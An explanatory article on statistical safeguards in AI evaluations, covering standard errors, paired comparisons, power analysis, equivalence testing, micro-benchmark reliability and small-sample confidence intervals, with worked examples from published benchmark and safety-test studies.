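# Statistical safeguards against underpowered or unreplicated results in AI evaluations

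## What an evaluation score estimates and how chance distorts it

In an AI evaluation, a model works through a set of questions, tasks or scenarios, and a scorer (a program, a person or another model) marks each answer. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and governments and outside researchers use them to judge what the model can do and how safely it behaves. The set is nearly always a small selection of the questions the evaluators could have asked, and language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so most scores depend partly on chance. Chance alone can produce a gap between two models, or a perfect score on a safety test, that would not appear in a second test.

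Other sciences have long had safeguards against this, and AI evaluators have been slow to adopt them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote that work on evaluations had largely ignored what those sciences know about analysing and planning experiments. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined six widely used benchmarks. Three of them (the knowledge test MMLU, the software-repair test SWE-bench and the puzzle test ARC-AGI) did not account even for the chance variation that comes from which questions they contain.

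### A gap of three items

Suppose one category of an evaluation has 20 items, each a single question, task or scenario. Models A and B each make one attempt at every item, where an attempt is one run of one model on one item. A passes 14 and B passes 11, so their reported scores are 70% and 55%, a lead of 15 points for A.

That lead is three items. If the models were equally good, each passing 62.5% of a very large pool of similar items, and their successes were unrelated, one or the other would lead by three or more items in about four out of ten draws of 20. An evaluator who declared the leader better on such a draw would be reporting a false positive, a difference declared real when there is none. If the true rates across the pool were instead 70% for A and 55% for B, B would still tie or beat A on 20 fresh items about one time in five. Results of 14 and 11 are unsurprising under either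 assumption.

The standard error puts a number on this. It is the typical distance, due to chance in sampling, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a share p of passes on n independent items, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For A this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 points, and for B about 11. A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the usual method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A's interval runs from about 50% to 90%, B's from about 33% to 77%. (The 1.96 rule assumes a large number of items, so at 20 these are rough figures.)

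For the gap itself, the simplest calculation treats the two scores as unrelated and combines their errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). That gives 15 points, as large as the gap. But A and B attempted the same items, and a paired comparison makes use of that fact. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item, which leaves a difference d of +1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error from the spread of those differences:

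SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ),

where d̄ is the average difference, here 0.15. The totals of 14 and 11 do not fix the answer, because they are compatible with very different patterns of agreement.

| Items only A passes | Items only B passes | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8 points | −1 to +31 |
| 5 | 2 | 13 points | −11 to +41 |
| 9 | 6 | 20 points | −23 to +53 |

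Even if A and B agree as closely as possible, with B passing no item that A fails, the interval still includes zero, so these 20 items do not establish that A is better.

Pairing still usually helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares it to giving two students the same exam. If one student took this year's exam and the other took last year's, the higher mark may only reflect an easier exam, so the same gap on a single exam is stronger evidence that one student is better. The benefit depends on the same items being hard for both models. If the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error). Miller reports a reduction of one third for such a case, but his formula and inputs give one half.

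### Which items, and which answers

A's 14 passes came out of two separate draws. The evaluators happened to choose these 20 items from all the similar ones they might have written, and on each item the model happened to produce one answer out of the many it might have given. Write xᵢ for the probability that the model passes item i on a single attempt, and K for the number of attempts per item. The variance of the score is then

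( variance of xᵢ between items + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / K ) / n.

Wang divides the chance error in a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers. Adding items reduces both, while adding attempts on the same items reduces only prediction noise.

Miller works through a case in which pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance of answers to the same item is 1/6. For 20 items, these variances give a standard error of about 11 points with one attempt per item and 7 points with ten, and it would still be 6.5 points with unlimited attempts.

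Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the noise in the answers directly by running coding agents (models that use software tools over many steps) ten times per configuration on the same 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst runs of a configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with single runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The formula for a proportion gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks. Noise in the answers therefore seems to account for only about a quarter of the variance, and the choice of tasks for the rest, which reruns on the same 500 tasks cannot reveal.

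Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and setting it to zero does not always remove the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied from run to run at that setting, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in some configurations. Miller also objects that it can increase the variance between items. In his example of a true/false test with evenly spread pass rates, a model at temperature zero always passes the items it used to pass more than half the time and always fails the others, which triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single attempt is unchanged, but extra attempts can no longer reduce any of it.

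The choice of items matters so much because items differ widely in difficulty. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models' scores through a programming interface with their scores in a chat window, and estimates a variance of 0.040 between items and 0.004 between AI systems. If the systems are not all tested on the same items, a lucky set can easily outweigh a real difference between them.

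The balance tends to reverse in paired comparisons. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the noise from the answers usually exceeds the noise from the items. Models with similar overall scores tend to fail on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation in difficulty. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the items typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the answers did. The pattern has exceptions, such as one coding test at low temperature, and all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Still, the finding suggests that extra attempts do more for a comparison between two models than for a single model's score.

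Besides these two sources of variation, a score depends on the evaluators' choice of prompt wording and, often, of a second model to act as judge. Messing points out that adding items does not reduce the variation from these choices, so an ordinary interval narrows around a value that may be wrong. In his safety-classification example, ordinary intervals contained the true value in 80% of repeated samples (their coverage), compared with 93% for intervals that allowed for these choices.

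### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Whether the error bar should reflect the choice of items depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

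Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate, 70%, but different uncertainty. If model A gave identical answers every time, its benchmark accuracy on the 20 items would be exactly 70%, with no standard error. Its generalized accuracy would still have a standard error of 10 points, because another 20 items might have suited it less well. With Miller's evenly spread difficulties and ten attempts per item, the standard error on 20 items is about 3 points for benchmark accuracy and 7 for generalized accuracy.

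The NIST team tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the common practice of averaging all the scores and dividing their standard deviation by √n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its model leads on those questions without having shown that the lead extends to others of the same kind.

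The report also recommends the generalized linear mixed model, which evaluators seldom use. In its simplest form, the model sets the log-odds of a pass equal to the AI system's ability minus the item's difficulty, and it treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. By fitting all systems and items together, it gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy in NIST's comparison. It also estimates how hard each item is and splits the variance between and within items. For example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about reading simple tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. On the task about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. The method requires more assumptions, and NIST claims the gain in precision only when the mixed model is well specified,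 though it adds that the method offers some ways to check the fit.

For some evaluations, the proper target is accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are public and a list of important unsolved problems. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, likewise treat the benchmark as the whole population and estimate a model's performance on it by asking only some of its questions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about the mathematics platform MathArena, checks its confidence intervals by simulating 1,000 new evaluations on the same questions, so a good result supports the intervals only for the average on those questions. For most other purposes, generalized accuracy seems the better target, since few people care about 20 particular questions for their own sake.

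Treating test items as a sample from a wider population has a weakness, because evaluators rarely draw the items at random from that population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark of how well models defend people against AI-written scams, computes its intervals by resampling its 20 families of scenarios and warns against reading them as guarantees about deployment. The intervals don't measure how much those families differ from the scams people meet in practice.

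### Underpowered and unreplicated results

Chance can undermine a finding in two ways that people often confuse. A result is underpowered if the test had too little data to detect an effect of the size in question. Statistical power is the probability of detecting such an effect when it exists. An unpaired test on 20 items has a power of roughly one in six for a true gap of 15 points. If that test finds no significant difference, the evaluator has learned very little about whether the models are equal. A result is unreplicated if nobody has tested it on different data.

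The comparison of A and B is both underpowered and unreplicated. Miller gives an invented example that is unreplicated but not underpowered, in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8. That is ample data for a gap of this size, but it is still only one test. A team that runs many comparisons of equally good models should expect about one in twenty to look significant at the usual threshold.

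A result can also be repeated without being measured precisely. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' reported GPQA-Diamond scores with results from its own runs. For Claude Opus 4.1, the developer reported 74.9% and Epoch AI measured 73.2%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The two scores agree, but with a standard error that large, a 5-point gap would also have counted as agreement. The rerun also used the same questions, so it tested the developer's reported score but not how the model would do on new questions.

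Official guidance now recommends some protection against both problems. *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to run several attempts per item, report uncertainty, use power analysis where possible, and keep the data for final scores separate from the data used to tune prompts. It was issued by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The wider set of safeguards begins with power analysis, which calculates before a test how many items are needed to detect a gap of a given size. Intervals suited to small samples replace the 1.96 rule where it fails, as when a model passes all 20 items and the formula gives an error of zero. Counting distinct items keeps an evaluator from treating 20 items with 50 attempts each as 1,000 independent observations. A minimum-sample rule withholds any result based on too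 few items, attempts or sources (a source is the template, passage or code repository that related items share). Split-half checks score two halves of the same test separately to see how well they agree. With held-back data, an evaluator looks for a finding in one part of the results and tests it on another part not used in the search. Independent replication tests the finding again with new runs, new items or a different team.

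## Statistical power and the number of items a comparison needs

The test of models A and B on 20 items had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, and the evaluators could have calculated this before running it. Power analysis links the size of the true gap, the number of items, the false-positive rate the evaluator accepts (usually 5%) and the power. An evaluator who knows roughly how noisy the scores are can calculate any one of these from the other three. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which still means missing one real effect in five.

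Solving for the gap gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a design detects with the chosen power. For A and B it is between 23 and 55 points, depending on how often the two models pass the same items, so a test of 20 items will reliably distinguish only very unequal models.

### The sample-size formula

Miller derives a formula for paired comparisons from the variance of the score difference on a single item. One part of that variance comes from the items. If x_A and x_B are the two models' probabilities of passing an item, the difference between them varies from item to item with variance

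ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2 Cov(x_A, x_B),

which is small when the same items are hard for both models. The rest comes from the answers. Each model's answers to the same item vary, on average, by σ_A² or σ_B², and making K_A or K_B attempts per item divides that variance by the number of attempts. Over n independent items, the standard error of the gap is therefore

SE = √( (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n ).

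The test declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which keeps false positives to 5%. If the true gap is δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84 SE. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the threshold, so δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE and δ = 2.80 SE. This is the minimum detectable effect. Substituting the standard error and solving for n gives

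n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a false-positive rate α of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a 20% chance β of missing the effect, so the squared bracket comes to 7.85. Since the formula divides by δ², detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items.

In Miller's first example, the evaluator wants to detect a gap of 3 points, ω² is 1/9 and the answers contain no noise. The formula gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or 969 items, and Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. That minimum seems optimistic for most evaluations, because models rarely answer without noise. If each model's answers have a variance of 1/6, the figure Miller uses elsewhere, and each model makes one attempt per item, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 items.

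His second example fixes the number of items at 198 and includes the noise in the answers. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one attempt per item and 7.5 points with ten. Ten attempts cost ten times as many runs but require no new questions, though no number of attempts would bring the figure below about 6.6 points. (Both examples set ω² at 1/9, which carries over the slip in Miller's figure for the benefit of pairing. The correct value of 1/12 lowers the results to 727 items in the first example and to 12.9 and 6.8 points in the second.)

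With one attempt per item, the variances in the formula add up to the disagreement rate (the share of items that exactly one of the two models passes) minus δ², so the evaluator can plan from the disagreement rate alone. Detecting a 3-point gap takes about 860 items if the models disagree on 10% of them and about 2,600 if they disagree on 30%.

### Why low power also spoils positive results

Low power causes evaluators to miss real differences and makes the differences they do find less trustworthy. Suppose the true gap between two models is 2 points and the standard error is also 2 points. An observed gap has to reach 3.9 points to be significant, which happens in only about 17% of repeated tests. Significant gaps are therefore at least about double the true gap, and they average about 5 points. Roughly one in a hundred of them has the wrong model ahead. If the test had enough items for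 80% power, the significant gaps would average about 2.25 points.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call these two faults by their statistical names, Type M errors, which exaggerate the magnitude of an effect, and Type S errors, which reverse its sign. Card and colleagues warn that underpowered tests will distort a whole literature if researchers publish only their significant findings.

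Low power also raises the share of findings that are false. Suppose a team tests 1,000 changes to a model, of which 100 bring a real improvement and 900 do nothing. With 17% power, the team detects 17 of the real improvements and gets about 45 false positives, so only about 27% of its significant differences are real. With 80% power, 64% are real. The false-positive rate is 5% in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at that rate will not notice the problem.

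### How much power evaluations have had

Card and colleagues ran the first large check of the statistical power of language-model tests, using GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tests) and SQuAD 2.0 (a reading-comprehension test). They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, which presented 57 of these comparisons as improvements on the best earlier result. They also obtained the individual answers of ten strong models and estimated from them how often a new model would agree with the best existing one. They used this estimate to calculate the minimum detectable effect for each test.

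| Test | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed improvement was well below what the test could reliably detect. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power, and they suggested enlarging MRPC and SST-2 or no longer using them to compare models. These are estimates from a regression, because most of the papers had not run a significance test.

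For tests where no simple formula exists, they recommend simulation. The researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial datasets that contain it, runs the planned test on each and counts how often the result is significant. Using this method, they estimated that a typical translation test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Comparisons based on human ratings had less power. In 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of these comparisons used 100 items or fewer, and most had three ratings per item. With rating noise typical of the datasets they examined, a design of 100 items and three raters could reliably detect only gaps of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

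Larger tests have not fully solved the problem, because the gaps at the top of a ranking are often small. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that calculates how many items a given gap requires or how much power a given test has. Chandrahas demonstrated it by reanalysing the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After he corrected for the 36 possible pairings, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant; these three ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. He had only total scores and so could not run a paired test, which might well have separated some of these models.

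The problem is harder for safety tests because the events they count are rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight test suites, most of them sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers, assuming that one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an improved model to 0.5%. The power to detect this halving was 14.9% for the smallest suite, XSTest (250 prompts), 22.6% for the widely cited AdvBench (520 prompts), and 59.3% for the largest, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. On AdvBench, the older model would give about five harmful answers and the improved one two or three, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

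Kaur estimates that 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model to test only for a reduction (a one-sided test), or 4,670 to test for a difference in either direction (a two-sided test). These figures are calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated. Evaluators usually give both models the same prompts, though, and comparing the results prompt by prompt (a paired comparison) could require far fewer. In the best case, where the improved model fails only on prompts that the older one also fails, about 1,300 would be enough for the one-sided test.

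Kaur assumed the harm rates in this audit and used only the size of each suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe and test for excessive refusal, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites have enough power. A suite too small to compare two models may still put a useful upper limit on one model's harm rate. But the audit's main finding looks sound, because a developer with a few hundred prompts has little chance of showing that a rare failure has become half as common.

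### What a null result leaves open

The value of a null result, in which a test finds no significant difference, depends on what differences the test could have detected. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result from a randomized trial on AI and biological risk. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One arm of 77 people could use language models and the internet, and the other arm of 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the first arm (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

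The researchers had planned for much higher numbers. They expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the language-model arm to finish, and for a difference of that size about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. To see what the trial could detect at the success rates that occurred, take 6.6% as the true rate without language models and write p for the rate with them. The standard error of the difference is then

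SE = √( 0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + p(1 − p) / 77 ).

The difference p − 0.066 reaches 2.80 standard errors when p is about 22%. For the one-sided test the researchers used, the required p is about 20%. Language models would have had to triple the success rate, or slightly more, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered and calculate that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

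The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate in the internet arm is 6.6%, the rate with language models could plausibly be from under 2% to about 17%. The paper's abstract concludes that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory procedures. The main outcome does not support that conclusion if a doubling counts as substantial, because the interval includes a doubling.

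Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, which gives information about every participant, including the great majority who never finished. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the researchers devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. An evaluator who expects few successes would do better to plan such measures from the start.

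### Equivalence needs its own test

A small test tends to give a non-significant result whether or not a difference exists. Under the usual rules, a developer who wants to claim that a change did no harm is therefore better off with a small test than a large one.

Equivalence testing removes that advantage. The evaluator first declares a margin m, the largest difference that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One is used to rule out that the new model is worse by m or more, and the other that it is better by m or more. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. With too few items, the interval is too wide to fit in that range, so the evaluator cannot claim equivalence.

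Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which store their weights at lower precision so that they can run on cheaper hardware. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, assembled 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, but exactly one of the two models was right on a median of 12% of items. Gains and losses on individual items mostly cancel out. The two scores were identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

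The disagreement rate also determines how many items an equivalence test needs. Suppose two models have the same true accuracy and disagree on 12% of items. On 1,000 items, the standard error of the gap is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points, and the 90% interval extends 1.8 points to either side. The evaluator can certify equivalence within 2 points only if the observed gap is smaller than 0.2 points, which happens about 14% of the time.

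Singh's formula for the required number of items is (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m², where d is the disagreement rate. It gives 1,855 items for this example, which seems too low. When the true difference is zero, the observed gap can be too large in either direction, so 80% power requires 1.28 instead of 0.842, which raises the number to about 2,570. With 1,855 items, the test would have about a 60% chance of certifying two equal models as equivalent.

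All of Singh's required item counts need to rise by the same proportion, nearly 40%, so his comparisons between benchmarks still hold. A typical compressed model disagrees with its original on 14% of MMLU items and 5% of GPQA items. Certifying equivalence therefore takes almost three times as many items on MMLU as on GPQA, even though GPQA is the harder test.

Singh then audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. He found 17 such claims in research papers, model documentation and vendors' pages, and 16 met the criteria he had fixed in advance. None of the 16 stated a margin beforehand. None came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks, so outsiders could not run the paired test. Five included too little information for Singh to assess their sample size.

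For the other 11, he applied a margin of 2 points and estimated the disagreement rate from similar public comparisons. Only one claim had too few items. The paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ used 1,838, and Singh's formula required 2,010. A disagreement rate of 11.9% instead of the estimated 13% would reverse that result. Singh's figures therefore don't show that these claims typically rest on too few items. The correction to the formula would raise the requirement for the GPTQ paper to about 2,780 and might show that other claims also had too few. The clearer problem is that the papers left out margins and item-level results.

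The evidence looks less favourable in Singh's wider collection, which combines older comparisons from volunteers who compressed 2023 models with newer ones from a single vendor. 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones were inconclusive, meaning they had too little data either to certify equivalence within 2 points or to detect a difference. Much of the contrast with the audit is probably because many of these comparisons cover a single small task, while the claims in the audit usually rest on larger benchmarks.

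### What very small subsets can rank

Some developers deliberately run fewer items than they have, because running a full benchmark on every version of a model is expensive. Researchers have therefore proposed micro-benchmarks, small subsets that stand in for the full benchmark, sometimes with as few as ten items. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how well such subsets rank models. They took published results for several hundred models on four benchmarks, used some of the models to help select the subsets, and tested the rankings on the others.

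The Minimum Detectable Ability Difference is adapted from the minimum detectable effect. It is the smallest difference between two models' scores on a full benchmark at which a subset of that benchmark ranks them in the same order at least 80% of the time. If this figure is 10 points, the subset can reliably rank models that are at least 10 points apart, but it will often rank closer pairs in the wrong order.

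With ten items, even the best selection method could order two models only if their scores differed by at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on GPQA. With ten random items from MMLU, the difference had to be 20 points. The advantage over random selection shrank as the subsets grew, and at about 250 items random selection did roughly as well as the other methods. At that size, every method could order models 2 points apart.

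Whether a small subset of items can rank models dependably depends on how close their scores are. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With subsets of 25 items, two models had to differ by at least 5 points to be ranked dependably, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close to rank dependably. The best models in a group usually score well above most of the others, which is why a tiny subset can often identify the top model while misordering those in the middle.

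The measure is also more lenient than a minimum detectable effect, because a subset only has to rank the models correctly, whether or not the gap is significant. For a random sample, getting the order right 80% of the time takes a true gap of about 0.84 standard errors, while getting a significant result that often takes 2.80. A subset that can order models 2 points apart would therefore need a gap of roughly 7 points to show a significant difference equally often. An 80% chance of the right order may be acceptable for a developer choosing between two training runs, where a wrong choice one time in five does little harm, but it is poor support for a public claim that one model is better.

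### Choosing an effect size without knowing it

To calculate power, an evaluator has to assume the size of the effect, which the test is meant to measure. Optimistic guesses lead to small tests, and even careful guesses can be badly wrong. In the biology trial, the researchers consulted experts and ran pilots but still expected a much higher success rate than they found. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, which were also far too high.

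The minimum detectable effect avoids most of this difficulty because nobody has to guess how large the true gap is. Miller points out that when the number of items is fixed, an evaluator can calculate the minimum detectable effect and then decide whether the test is worth running. Card and colleagues similarly recommend calculating power for a range of possible effects. For Miller's 198 items, on his assumptions, the results are as follows.

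| True gap | Power with one attempt per item | Power with ten attempts per item |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 10% | 20% |
| 5 points | 18% | 46% |
| 10 points | 56% | 96% |
| 15 points | 89% | over 99% |

The calculation still needs an estimate of the noise, which is partly guesswork. In the biology trial, the noise depended on how many people would succeed without language models. At the expected rate of 18.8%, the trial could have detected a doubling of the success rate, but at the actual rate it could detect only a tripling or more. Noise is easier to estimate for benchmarks, because there is plenty of data from earlier models. On SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found that two models' rate of agreement on a set of practice questions predicted their agreement on the real test, with a correlation of 0.99.

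They also warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap. A result that only just reaches significance always appears to have had about 50% power, whatever the true gap, so the figure adds nothing to the significance test. Hong and colleagues took the success rate from the internet arm but avoided this mistake by calculating power for hypothetical effects instead of the observed one.

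The evaluator still has to judge which effects are consequential enough to be worth detecting, and detecting them can be expensive. If a doubling of novices' success would matter to biosecurity policy, a trial with the success rates that Hong and colleagues saw would need about 320 people per arm to detect it with 80% power in a two-sided test, or about 250 in a one-sided test. That is three to four times as many participants as they had, each attending 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

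## Error bars and clean results when there are few items

The usual confidence interval and power formulas assume that an average score is normally distributed around its true value. The central limit theorem guarantees this only as the number of items grows. With a few dozen items the approximation can be poor, and it is worst for scores near 0% or 100%, which are now common for the strongest models and on many safety tests.

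### Forty problems out of 41

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the research-level part, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public and the main scores use only the private ones, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. Astra therefore probably solved 40 of 41 (42 of 43 would be 97.7%).

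When a model solves 40 of 41 problems, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.976 × 0.024 / 41), or 2.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from 92.8% to 102.3%. A pass rate above 100% is impossible, but the more serious fault is that the lower end is too high. A model with a true pass rate of 90% would solve at least 40 of the 41 problems about one time in 14, so the interval excludes a plausible value.

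The formula fails because it estimates the noise from the observed score. If Astra had failed four problems, its standard error would have been 4.6 points, nearly twice as large. A lucky run therefore makes a model look both better and more precisely measured than it is. On any set of 14 or more items, the interval extends past 100% when a model fails one, two or three items, and has zero width when it fails none.

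Any such interval, when used to estimate generalized accuracy, applies to a wider pool of similar problems. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, calls this pool the "question universe". For Tier 4, it consists of other problems with known solutions that mathematicians might have written and vetted in the same way.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Astra scored 3%, presumably two of the 68. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −1% to 7%, although a score can't be negative. Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, so even a sound interval would not estimate how many of the 652 Astra could resolve.

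Error bars also don't account for faulty items. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. In a set of 41 problems, one wrong answer in the key moves a score by 2.4 percentage points.

### Three intervals for small samples

Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, calculates the noise from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed score. A candidate θ belongs in the interval if the observed share p lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of it:

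(p − θ)² ≤ z² θ(1 − θ) / n.

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two ends,

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The centre of the interval moves from the observed score towards 50%, and the ends never pass 0% or 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities. For k passes, its lower end is the true pass rate at which k or more passes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer passes would have a 2.5% chance. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be.

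The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian, so the evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution of belief about the pass rate before the test. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally credible, then after k passes in n items the updated belief is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, an interpretation that a confidence interval does not allow.

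| Method | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 40 of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 49.9% to 90.1% | 100% to 100% | 92.8% to 102.3% |
| Wilson | 48.1% to 85.5% | 83.9% to 100% | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 45.7% to 88.1% | 83.2% to 100% | 87.1% to 99.9% |
| Beta-Bernoulli | 47.8% to 85.4% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 87.4% to 99.4% |

The three alternatives nearly agree, and for a score of 40 out of 41 they put the lower end of the interval more than 5 percentage points below the usual one. Evaluators can also use the Bayesian approach to estimate the probability that one model is better than another, which is usually what they want to know. For models A and B, which passed 14 and 11 of 20 items, the probability that A is better is about 83%, if the evaluator ignores the fact that both models answered the same items.

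### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often different intervals contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they simulated 200 sets of results each for 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the usual 95% interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also fell short. Wilson's interval and the Beta-Bernoulli interval came close to their stated coverage even on the smallest sets.

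Perfect scores and zeros account for most of the shortfall in coverage. When true rates are spread evenly, every number of passes from 0 to n is equally likely, so two in every n + 1 sets score either 0 or n. Their intervals have zero width and always miss the true rate. At 100 items, these sets account for 2 percentage points of the 7.5% miss rate, and at 10 items they alone produce a miss rate of 18%.

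The 92.5% is therefore an average over models of all abilities, and coverage is considerably worse for strong models. With 100 items, the usual interval contains the true rate in 94.3% of samples when that rate is 50%, but in only 87.7% when it is 95%. Wilson's interval contains a true rate of 95% in 96.6% of samples.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval did well partly because the simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution as the prior, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83% and kept the flat prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small sets, which is safer than being too narrow, and improved as the sets grew.

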